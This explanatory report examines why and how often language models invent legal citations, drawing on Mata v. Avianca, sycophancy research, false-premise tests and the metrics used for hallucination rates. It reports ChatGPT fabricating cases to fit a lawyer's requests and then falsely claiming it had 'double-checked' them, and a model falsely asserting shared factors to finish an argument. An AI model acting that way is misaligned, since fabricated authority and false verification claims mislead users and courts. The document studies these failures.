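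Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and another to the nonexistent "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

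Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the model before its chat training, so chat training probably attached refusals to an existing signal. The signal tracks whether the model recognizes an entity, not whether its beliefs about that entity are correct. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up that went beyond English, found that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that the same kind of intervention still worked on that false belief.

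Neither team tested case names, and apparently no one else has published such a test, so applying the mechanism to law is an inference. If it does apply, a model should be more likely to invent an answer about a case with a famous party or a common title, such as "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", than about a case between two unknown people. When a lawyer asks for "a case holding that" a certain rule applies, the request contains no case name, but the familiar legal topic might be enough to suppress a refusal.

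This explanation calls for caution even outside law. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Boosting the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the Michael Jordan question, so they had found only part of the mechanism. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that role-play also affects refusals. Asking a model to play a child strengthened "I don't know" for a question it could otherwise answer.

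### When the right holding is missing

The most direct legal evidence comes from Demir, who used CaseHOLD, a test built from American court opinions. Each item is a passage that cites a case, with the court's short description of the holding removed, and the model must pick that description from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer.

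In one altered item, a court cites *In re Bernal* while declining to add a remedy that looks better in hindsight. All six generative models chose the replacement holding, which concerned claims and remedies pursued too late.

Demir also tested four decision models, a type that the company TypeSafe introduced with its model Jev in September 2026. Decision models use a language model as their base but return a probability for each option instead of text.

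| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
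| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |

Random guessing among the six options would pick a holding 83% of the time, so the two weakest generative models did about as badly as chance on the altered items. Jev was the most cautious, but when the correct holding was present, it rejected it about one time in four and fairly often chose a wrong one. Across both kinds of item, Demir's figures imply that about 18% of Jev's answers were wrong citations, compared with about 19% of Gemini's.

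Demir thinks the two types differ because developers reward generative models for answering and train decision models to give accurate probabilities. The results fit this explanation only loosely. Two of the four decision models chose a holding in more than half of the altered items, and Gemini did better than three of the four. The experiment also did not vary the generative models' training or grading.

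Asking a model how sure it is would not have solved the problem. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding for 60% of the items that had no correct holding, and its average stated confidence in these wrong choices was 91%. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence substantially reduced the errors, but finding a suitable cutoff requires testing the model on questions with known answers.

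These rates probably do not describe the strongest systems. Demir used mostly small, inexpensive generative models and ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, except for GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. The models could return only the letter of an option, so they could not explain a doubt. More reasoning might help, although Demir cites AbstentionBench, a test across twenty datasets, in which training for reasoning sometimes made models worse at abstaining. The task also differs from legal research because every option was a real holding and the models never had to write a citation.

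Combining the two types worked better than either alone. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the other items to a person. On 3,720 items, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost. The share of items sent for review even though the correct holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The full review workload would be larger, because that figure excludes items with no correct holding. A cheaper pair, GLM 5.3 Flash with pplx-decider, cut wrong citations to 12.8% at about a ninth of the cost of Gemini alone.

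Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. If they are equally bad, a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, a combination was best for every pair that Demir tested. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person and left wrong citations at about 2% or less. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio, which must differ between someone drafting a first motion alone and a firm filing an appeal.

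## Does a model shape invented authority to what the user wants?

An invented case in a court filing nearly always helps the side that cited it. This is weak evidence that models invent cases to suit the user, because a lawyer who received an unhelpful case would have left it out. To tell, we need to know what the user asked for. *Mata v. Avianca* is useful here because the lawyer gave the court his chat history.

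### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case as too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years to sue. But Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, which automatically halted most lawsuits against it. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that this halt, called a stay, had also paused, or "tolled", the two-year limit.

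Schwartz worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". Castel, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, went through Schwartz's prompts in his June 2023 sanctions order.

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the treaty. It described the law in general terms, said the answer depended on the country where the plaintiff sued, and then said that a bankruptcy filing does pause the limit. It cited no cases. Schwartz later told it to "provide case law in support", to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had paused the limit, and to "show me more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up." In the prompts Castel quotes, Schwartz never asks whether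 courts had rejected the argument.

The best-known invention, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was just what Schwartz had asked for. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, reproduces the passage from the brief, in which a trial judge has dismissed passengers' claims as too late and a federal appeals court agrees with the passengers that bankruptcy proceedings had paused the Montreal Convention's time limit. In another passage, the court says it had already accepted such a pause under an older treaty, the Warsaw Convention, and sees "no reason why the same rule should not apply" to the newer one.

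*Varghese* cites a 2008 appeals decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, for the older rule. That decision does not exist either. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, but it concerned damages for the loss of a relative's companionship and did not discuss the bankruptcy stay.

In *Miller v. United Airlines*, an opinion ChatGPT invented, a real plane crash is combined with a made-up bankruptcy that the argument depended on. The opinion concerns the 1991 crash of United Airlines Flight 585 and states that United filed for bankruptcy in December 1992. Castel found no public record of a United bankruptcy around that time; the airline filed in 2002. But Flight 585 flew from Denver to Colorado Springs, so a treaty on international flights was an odd basis for the claim.

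The cases ChatGPT invented reached the conclusion Schwartz wanted, but they fitted his argument only on the surface, and their facts were inconsistent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The case starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had refused to let him board an overbooked flight. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, seems to confuse the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent.

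Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It answered that the cases were real and that he could find them through Westlaw and LexisNexis. In a reply that Willison quotes, it apologised for earlier confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that *Varghese* "does indeed exist", though Willison points out that it had no way to double-check.

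It is not clear which answer Schwartz was hoping for. He first told the court that ChatGPT had assured him of its reliability, and later said he already suspected the case was fake when he asked ChatGPT about it. Castel held these shifting accounts against him. Castel also found that Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept silent, and that Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without reading any of the cases. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

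On 27 May 2023, Willison asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for a complete summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it produced a realistic summary, and sometimes it apologised and said it could find no information about the case.

### Why the cases fitted the argument

One explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that, in such judgments, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on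 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither example involved invented case law, but a rater who doesn't look up citations would probably prefer an answer citing a case that fits perfectly to one saying there is none.

A model could also produce the same cases by imitating legal briefs, without any training on approval. In a brief, a lawyer states a point and then cites a case that supports it. When a user states a point and asks for support, a supporting case is the most likely continuation.

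A third explanation is the wording of the request. The request to "show me specific holdings" where bankruptcy paused the limit assumes that such holdings exist. If none do, it is a false-premise question, and the model may answer as if they did and make up the details.

All three could have contributed in *Mata*. Schwartz wanted the cases, asked for them to support an argument and assumed they existed, so the chat history can't separate the three effects. His later questions are slightly more informative. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, a model that simply agreed with the user might have said yes. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often gave up correct answers when a user doubted them, but ChatGPT maintained false ones when Schwartz questioned it. Willison thinks it was imitating conversations, in which people asked whether they are sure commonly say they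 have double-checked.

Changing one part of the request at a time would be a better test:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | Say which side the user represents, but ask a neutral question about the law | Invented cases lean towards the user's side |
| Imitation of briefs | Ask for a brief for one side, and vary whether the user belongs to that side | Invented cases fit the brief, whoever the user is |
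| False premise | Replace "show me cases where" with "are there any cases where" | The model invents far fewer cases |

The first comparison would be clearest if researchers could also run it on the same model before it was trained on approval, because any lean towards the user's side should be weaker then.

Researchers already use similar methods on other topics. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes studies with matched prompts, which vary the user's stance while keeping the task the same, and others that check whether a model changes its answer when the user disagrees. Apparently no one has published a matched test that counts invented legal citations.

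A model may accept a false claim because it appears in the prompt, whether or not it comes from the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets out an experiment to test this. It takes questions that a model normally answers correctly and adds a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, attributed to different sources. If the claim misleads the model just as often when it doesn't come from the user, at least part of what looks like sycophancy is a general tendency to be swayed by whatever the prompt contains. The experiment also varies who will see the answer, because a model that only goes along with the user should behave differently when the user can't see what it writes.

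There is some evidence of this general tendency in law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested models on legal and medical questions with authoritative-looking material that was sometimes misleading. The larger models resisted the misleading material less. On one index, where a lower score means weaker resistance, a Llama 3.1 model scored 46.9 and GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.66. These models come from different developers, so size may not be the only cause. The larger models also gained more from valid material, so they may rely more on whatever they read, whether or not it is right. Some models resisted unexpectedly well when asked to pick the incorrect answer, which the paper takes as a sign that the usual format encourages them to agree with the material.

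Models also defer to the user more easily on questions they can't answer correctly. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that sycophancy was consistently more common on questions that models had got wrong without pressure than on those they had got right. Writing out reasoning first protected correct answers better than incorrect ones. The questions were not about law, but if the pattern holds there, a user's preferred theory should have the most influence on obscure points, where the model has also learned the fewest real cases.

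### Questions with a false premise

Of the three explanations, researchers have tested false premises most directly in law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models of the time two kinds of misleading question about real cases. They asked about a judge's dissent in an appeal where that judge had not dissented, and about the year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. They counted any answer that went along with the premise as a hallucination, and any failure to give the requested information as a success.

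Google's PaLM 2 accepted the false premise 99% of the time, GPT-4 69%, GPT-3.5 52% and Meta's Llama 2 only 2%. The models accepted false overrulings more often than false dissents. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on this test, although it made fewer errors on the study's ordinary case questions, so a model that is more accurate on ordinary questions is not necessarily better at rejecting false premises.

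Llama 2's score is misleading. It often rejected the premise by saying that the case or judge did not exist, although all the cases and judges were real. Dahl and colleagues still counted these replies as successes because they measured only whether a model accepted the premise. On a separate task, they asked the models whether real cases existed. When the prompt included a few sample questions and answers, Llama 2 got essentially all 15,000 cases wrong. Without the samples, it got between 16% and 30% wrong, depending on the level of court. The other models tended to say that any case existed, which also earned them good scores because the task included only real cases. A fair test therefore needs both true and false premises, or a model can do well by always giving the same answer.

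Dahl and colleagues describe accepting a false premise as a kind of sycophancy, or possibly a more general cognitive error. They use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a belief that the model would otherwise reject. But the experiment did not establish whether the models knew how each judge had voted, and a model that didn't know may have guessed. The questions also gave no hint that the user wanted the judge to have dissented. The experiment therefore shows that models accept false premises, but gives little evidence about whether they shape answers to what the user wants.

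A later Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), found much less of a problem. The researchers included 22 false-premise questions in a test of GPT-4 and three commercial tools that search legal databases. Accuracy was higher on these questions than on any other type. The researchers found that sycophancy contributed to 6% of one commercial tool's errors, 3% of another's and none of the third's.

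The tools did fail on some false premises. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct a user who thought Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. It also gave other false information about the case. LexisNexis's tool did better with a question about the time limit for certain retaliation claims by employees. It explained that the question's premise was mistaken and cited the statute as amended by Congress.

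The two studies are hard to compare. Dahl and colleagues asked closed-book questions about thousands of cases, many of them obscure. The tools in the other study could search, and they were tested on only 22 questions, so a single answer changes a tool's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

More importantly, neither study tested a request like Schwartz's. Someone who asks why Ginsburg dissented has made a factual mistake and gains nothing if the model agrees. A search can also easily expose the mistake, because the published decision lists how each justice voted. A lawyer looking for support has a reason to want a particular answer, and there is often no document showing that no court has accepted the argument. The search will return cases on related points, and the model has to conclude that none of them supports the argument. Magesh and colleagues note that accuracy was lower on the kinds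 of question attorneys ask in practice.

The low shares for sycophancy may also be underestimates, because when a tool misreads a real holding in the user's favour, the mistake can look like poor legal reasoning. To tell whether the user's aim caused the mistake, a researcher would have to ask for the opposite conclusion and see whether the tool then misread the holding the other way.

### Arguing without a basis

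*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the lawyer's situation by testing eight models on legal argument in artificial trade secret disputes. Each case was a list of "factors", standard facts that favour one side. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the company took security measures, and it helps the defendant if the information was available elsewhere. The model received a current case and two precedents. It had to argue for the plaintiff from one precedent, answer for the defendant from the other, and then write the plaintiff's rebuttal.

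In 30 of the disputes, the current case had no factor in common with either precedent, so there was no basis for comparing them. The prompt told the models to say so and stop. The table shows how often they did. It also gives the number of factors a model falsely attributed to a case, as a percentage of all the real factors in the three cases.

| Model | Stopped as instructed (out of 30) | False factors, comparison possible | False factors, no basis for comparison |
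|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 17 | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 7 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 7.6% | 15.1% |

In total, the models still produced an argument in 174 of 240 attempts. Zhang and colleagues stress that these arguments mostly used facts that were in the cases, so they see the problem as more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of accuracy. GPT-4o, for instance, listed real facts that helped the plaintiff but did not appear in the precedent.

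Their figures suggest that the models also invented some factors. All eight models had a higher rate of false factors when there was no basis for comparison, and the rate rose nearly fourfold for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. The DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had no factors in common. It then falsely claimed that the current case and the precedent shared two factors, which was what the argument needed. The rates are approximate because another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the factors from each argument.

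The results are better explained by imitation of legal briefs than by a tendency to please one side, since the models had to argue for both. They are also consistent with a simpler tendency to complete any task in the prompt. Demir's models also chose wrong holdings when there was no client to please. But the eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt included the precedents, so no model had to invent a case.

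*DLawBench* (2026) tests models as lawyers in multi-turn consultations with a client. It finds that models can adopt the client's account of the dispute as the starting point of their analysis, then use their legal knowledge to support that account without checking it. The scoring distinguishes between following a client's account that has some basis and inventing support for a theory that favours the client. The models' behaviour looks more like sycophancy than the trade-secret results do, but a model may also follow the client because it has little else to go on. Researchers could separate these explanations by presenting the same dispute from each party's side in turn and checking whether the invented support changes sides too.

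### People without a lawyer

People who go to court without a lawyer have more reason to worry about this. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite figures showing that at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 and in about three-quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year. In New York eviction proceedings, 98% of tenants had no lawyer in 2013.

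Suppose a tenant believes that landlords can't evict anyone in winter, and asks a chatbot for the case that established this rule. If the tenant's state has no such rule, the tenant has given the chatbot a false premise, shown which side he or she is on and asked for support. A housing lawyer would probably know that the rule doesn't exist, or at least look up the case before relying on it. The tenant may trust the answer more readily because it confirms what he or she already thought.

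Lou and Shin consider this the most worrying way for a model to fail self-represented litigants, and probably the most likely. These users often rely on popular misconceptions about the law, and they are the least able to spot an error in the reply. They also leave out facts that matter. In one study that Lou and Shin cite, models given incomplete requests filled in the missing details without saying so 41.1% of the time. The requests in that study weren't for case law, so it is plausible but unproven that models invent authorities in the same way.

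Dahl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that the models they tested accepted false premises more often about lower-court cases than about Supreme Court cases. Most litigants never get beyond the lower courts. Legal training does not guarantee protection, though, since Schwartz had practised law for about 30 years.

A user can at least remove the premise from the request by asking whether any court has accepted an argument and which courts have rejected it. No one seems to have measured how much this reduces invented citations. The user also has to suspect that the argument might be wrong, and the tenant in the example has no reason to.

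## How is a legal hallucination rate defined and calculated?

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. To calculate it, researchers have to decide what counts as an error, whether to count citations, answers or questions, how to treat refusals, and what to check the answers against. Studies of legal AI differ on all four, which makes their percentages hard to compare. For example, Liu and colleagues report 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o and Dahl and colleagues report 58% for GPT-4, but the two teams tested different models and counted different things.

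### What counts as an error

Magesh and colleagues grade each answer in two steps, first deciding whether it is correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement makes an answer incorrect, even one that has little to do with the question. A true but incomplete answer still counts as correct.

The second step, which applies only to correct answers, is to check their sources. An answer is grounded if relevant legal sources support its main points. It is misgrounded if it cites a source that does not apply or does not support the point it is cited for, and ungrounded if it gives no source for a main point. Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

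The paper illustrates the scheme with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court recognised that right in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015. *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning, does not address it.

| Answer | Correctness | Sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
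| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents the model received, even if those documents are the wrong ones. If a tool retrieves a Texas decision for a question about Ohio law and describes it faithfully, the answer is grounded by that definition, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded. They also treat a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, though they concede that the case might still give a lawyer a starting point.

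Companies that sell legal research tools have used narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues say can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations as hallucinations. Another defined hallucinations as answers that "sound plausible but are completely false", which would exclude answers that are partly right.

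Magesh and colleagues object that, under LexisNexis's definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and never hallucinate. When they asked LexisNexis's tool about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

A narrow definition can still be useful if the researchers state it. Liu and colleagues count a citation as hallucinated only if the case does not exist or its name does not match its number. They exclude wrong page numbers, misquotations and misrepresented holdings, and describe the result as a conservative lower bound. Anyone with access to Westlaw can repeat the check with little need for judgment.

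### Citations, answers and averages

Liu and colleagues' 1.23% is a per-citation rate, the share of all citations that were false. GPT-5.1's rate was 6.57%. Someone about to file a document may care more about the chance that it contains at least one false citation. If errors are independent, that chance for a document with n citations and a per-citation rate of p is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a document with ten citations has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.9343¹⁰) of containing at least one error. At a rate of 1.23%, the chance is about 12%. With twenty citations, the chances are 74% and 22%. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the share of documents with an error can rise even when the per-citation rate does not.

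Errors are probably not independent, because a document on an obscure subject is likely to contain several. At 6.57%, the average ten-citation document has about 0.66 false citations. The share of documents with at least one could range from 6.6%, if every false citation were in a document with nine other false ones, to 66%, if no document had more than one. Because errors tend to cluster, the true share is probably somewhat below the 49% expected if they were independent.

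Magesh and colleagues report a per-response rate, the share of answers with at least one error. This measure penalises long answers. LexisNexis's tool had a rate of 17% and Westlaw's 33%, but Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and LexisNexis's 219, excluding refusals. If errors were spread evenly through the text, LexisNexis's tool would have a rate of about 26% with 350-word answers, so length may explain part of the gap.

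Another method is to calculate a rate for each answer and then average the rates, which gives an answer with one citation as much weight as an answer with twelve. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) did this for four models that each answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. In one check against a database, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best average, with 85.5% of citations found. But if all citations are pooled, it has the worst result, with 354 of its 483 citations found (73%), compared with 77% to 79% for the other three models.

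### Refusals

Dahl and colleagues count a refusal as free of hallucination because it contains no false statement about the law. They note that refusals were generally rare, but refusals largely determined the result on one task. The researchers showed models a few sample answers, then gave them the names of federal district court cases and asked for the citations. GPT-4's hallucination rate was 27.0% and GPT-3.5's was 94.2%, but GPT-4 declined to answer 72.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 5.4%. When they gave a citation, both models were wrong more than 99% of the time.

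GPT-4's lower hallucination rate does not mean that it could give more correct citations. It was still safer to use, because a refusal doesn't lead anyone to search for a nonexistent case.

Excluding incomplete answers also changes the rates for commercial tools. LexisNexis's tool and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of Magesh and colleagues' 202 questions, or 17%. LexisNexis's tool gave 37 incomplete answers and Practical Law's gave 128. Without those, the rates are 34 out of 165 (21%) and 34 out of 74 (46%). The 17% rate estimates how often a question leads to a false answer. The higher rates are more useful to someone who already has a full answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

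The wording of a refusal can affect its grade. When a question had a false premise, Magesh and colleagues marked "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal.

### Records and self-contradiction

Dahl and colleagues checked answers in two ways. For nine of their fourteen tasks, they compared each answer with a record, such as a database that lists who wrote each opinion. For N questions, the formula is:

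hallucination rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[answer ≠ record]

The bracketed term is 1 if the answer differs from the record and 0 if it matches, and Σ adds up these values for all the questions. The result is the share of answers that were wrong, with refusals counted as 0.

The other five tasks, such as stating a case's central holding, had no record that software could easily compare with an answer. Dahl and colleagues instead asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other:

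hallucination rate ≥ (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[first answer contradicts second answer]

When a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one must be false. Counting these contradictions gives only a lower bound on the hallucination rate, because a model can also give the same false answer each time. For example, when asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to say that the case had ended there, although the Court sends many cases back to lower courts. The method did not detect this mistake because GPT-4 repeated it.

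The formula also needs a qualification, because a contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false. Suppose each answer independently has a 90% chance of being correct. Exactly one of the two will be wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), although the error rate is only 10%. The share of questions with at least one false answer is at least the contradiction rate, while the share of individual answers that are false is at least half that rate.

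Checking for self-contradiction seems to have missed many errors. Liu and colleagues took 300 of the models' statements of central holdings from Dahl and colleagues' data and checked them by hand in Westlaw. They found that 258 (86%) were false, while the estimate based on self-contradiction was at least 63% for this task. However, the 300 statements may not be typical of the full set.

### Gaps in the database

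Checking against incomplete records can also overstate the hallucination rate. A program that treats every failed search as an invention will count any real authority missing from the database as a hallucination.

Ovcharov measured how large this effect can be by checking the same 400 answers against two versions of a database drawn from Ukrainian court decisions, an early one and a much larger one built about ten weeks later. A statute article counted as real if any decision in the database had cited it.

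| | Early database | Later database |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | About 467,000 | 331 million |
| Apparent hallucination rates | 15% to 21% | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| Models, best first | Claude Haiku 4.5, Pixtral Large, Nova Pro, Nova Lite | Nova Pro, Pixtral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Lite |

The early database was missing whole groups of articles. When asked about customs violations, a fifth system, which searched legal documents before answering, cited the six consecutive articles on liability for customs offences. None was in the early database, so all six counted as hallucinations. Ovcharov checked all 54 of this system's citations that were missing from the early database against a separate register of legislation, and every one was a real article.

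Rarely cited articles are the most likely to be missing from an incomplete citation database. If a database contains a random share p of all citation records, an article that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The early database had about one record for every 700 in the later one. At that ratio, an article with 100 citations has a 13% chance of appearing, and one with 5,000 is almost certain to. Ovcharov simulated this by randomly removing records from the later database, without using any information about how reliable the models were. The simulated scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the early ones on average.

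The later database rejected only four distinct citations. Two were invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. One was a real article that no decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed provision.

The change in the models' order is not evidence that any of them was better, because no two models differed reliably at any database size when Ovcharov repeatedly resampled the 100 questions. Checking citations against a large database can identify invented article numbers, but nearly all the citations pass, so ranking the models takes far more than 100 questions. The study covered only statutes in one country. Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse for case law, where databases have more gaps, but has not tested this.

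In the first version of the paper, Ovcharov presented the early figures as real hallucination rates. They seemed credible partly because they were close to the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found, although their figures were rates per answer and included many other kinds of error.

A database that contains only current law creates a similar problem, because citations to repealed law could look invented when checked against it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that about one in six judgments of Thailand's Administrative Courts cites law that has since been repealed. The paper's collection contains every dated version of every Thai statute section, so repealed sections can still be found in it.

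Whether an answer is correct can also depend on the date. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to her dead sister's old-age payment because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. If a model's answer relies on the current text and concludes that the woman should receive the money, it is wrong about her case.

### Graders and sample size

Software can look up a case number, but a person usually has to read the source to judge whether it supports the point it is cited for. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, three people graded the AI answers by hand. A fourth person, who knew the grading scheme only from its written instructions, regraded a random sample of 48 answers and gave the same grade on 41 of them (85.4%).

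Some matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, with graders disagreeing on about one answer in seven, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. By a common convention, a kappa above 0.60 is "substantial" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". If no grader is consistently stricter, the disagreements largely cancel out in the overall hallucination rate, but a consistently stricter grader would report a higher rate.

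Dahl and colleagues tested GPT-4's judgments of contradiction in the same way. On 100 questions, GPT-4's kappa was 0.87 with one researcher and 0.77 with another, and the two researchers' kappa with each other was 0.79. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, though all three could have missed the same contradictions.

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) use a finer test that compares each claim about a case with the full opinion and labels it Supported, Refuted or Not Found. Not Found covers claims that the opinion neither supports nor contradicts, which a grader looking only for contradictions would miss. The best language models agreed with the labels on up to 97% of 3,396 claims.

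A grader that is right 97% of the time, on both supported and unsupported claims, can still distort a low hallucination rate. If 5% of a tool's claims are unsupported, the grader will correctly flag 4.85% of all claims and wrongly flag another 2.85%, for a measured rate of 7.7%.

Hand grading also limits the number of questions. For a rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

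1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 202 questions and a rate of 33%, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 40%. To halve that margin, Magesh and colleagues would have had to grade 808 answers from each tool. Dahl and colleagues could check many answers automatically, so they used 5,000 cases from each level of court for most tasks, for a margin of at most 1.4 points.

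These margins cover only the error from sampling questions at random. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they say their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate on the questions lawyers generally ask. Only the companies that run the tools know what those questions are.

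## How often do general models invent case law when they answer from memory?

When general models answer from memory, published error rates on case law range from about 1% to nearly 90%. Most of that range comes from differences in what the models were asked to do. More than half of the answers were false when researchers asked four models from 2023 about randomly chosen federal cases. When researchers had ChatGPT models draft court documents and choose which cases to cite, between about 1% and 25% of the citations were false.

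### Questions about random federal cases

Dahl and colleagues ran the first systematic test. They drew 5,000 published decisions from each of three levels of federal court: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They balanced the samples over time, so an appeals decision from the 1890s was as likely to be chosen as one from the 1990s.

They asked fourteen kinds of question. The easiest were about facts printed at the top of an opinion, such as the court or the author. Harder ones were about the opinion's contents, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision. The hardest were about legal substance, such as the central holding or whether two cases agree.

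On the tasks that the researchers could check against records, GPT-4 was wrong an average of 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69%, Google's PaLM 2 72% and Meta's Llama 2 88%. All four models are long out of date, so these figures are a historical baseline. The table gives GPT-4's error rates on some of the tasks.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
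| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | Not asked |
| Give a quotation from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
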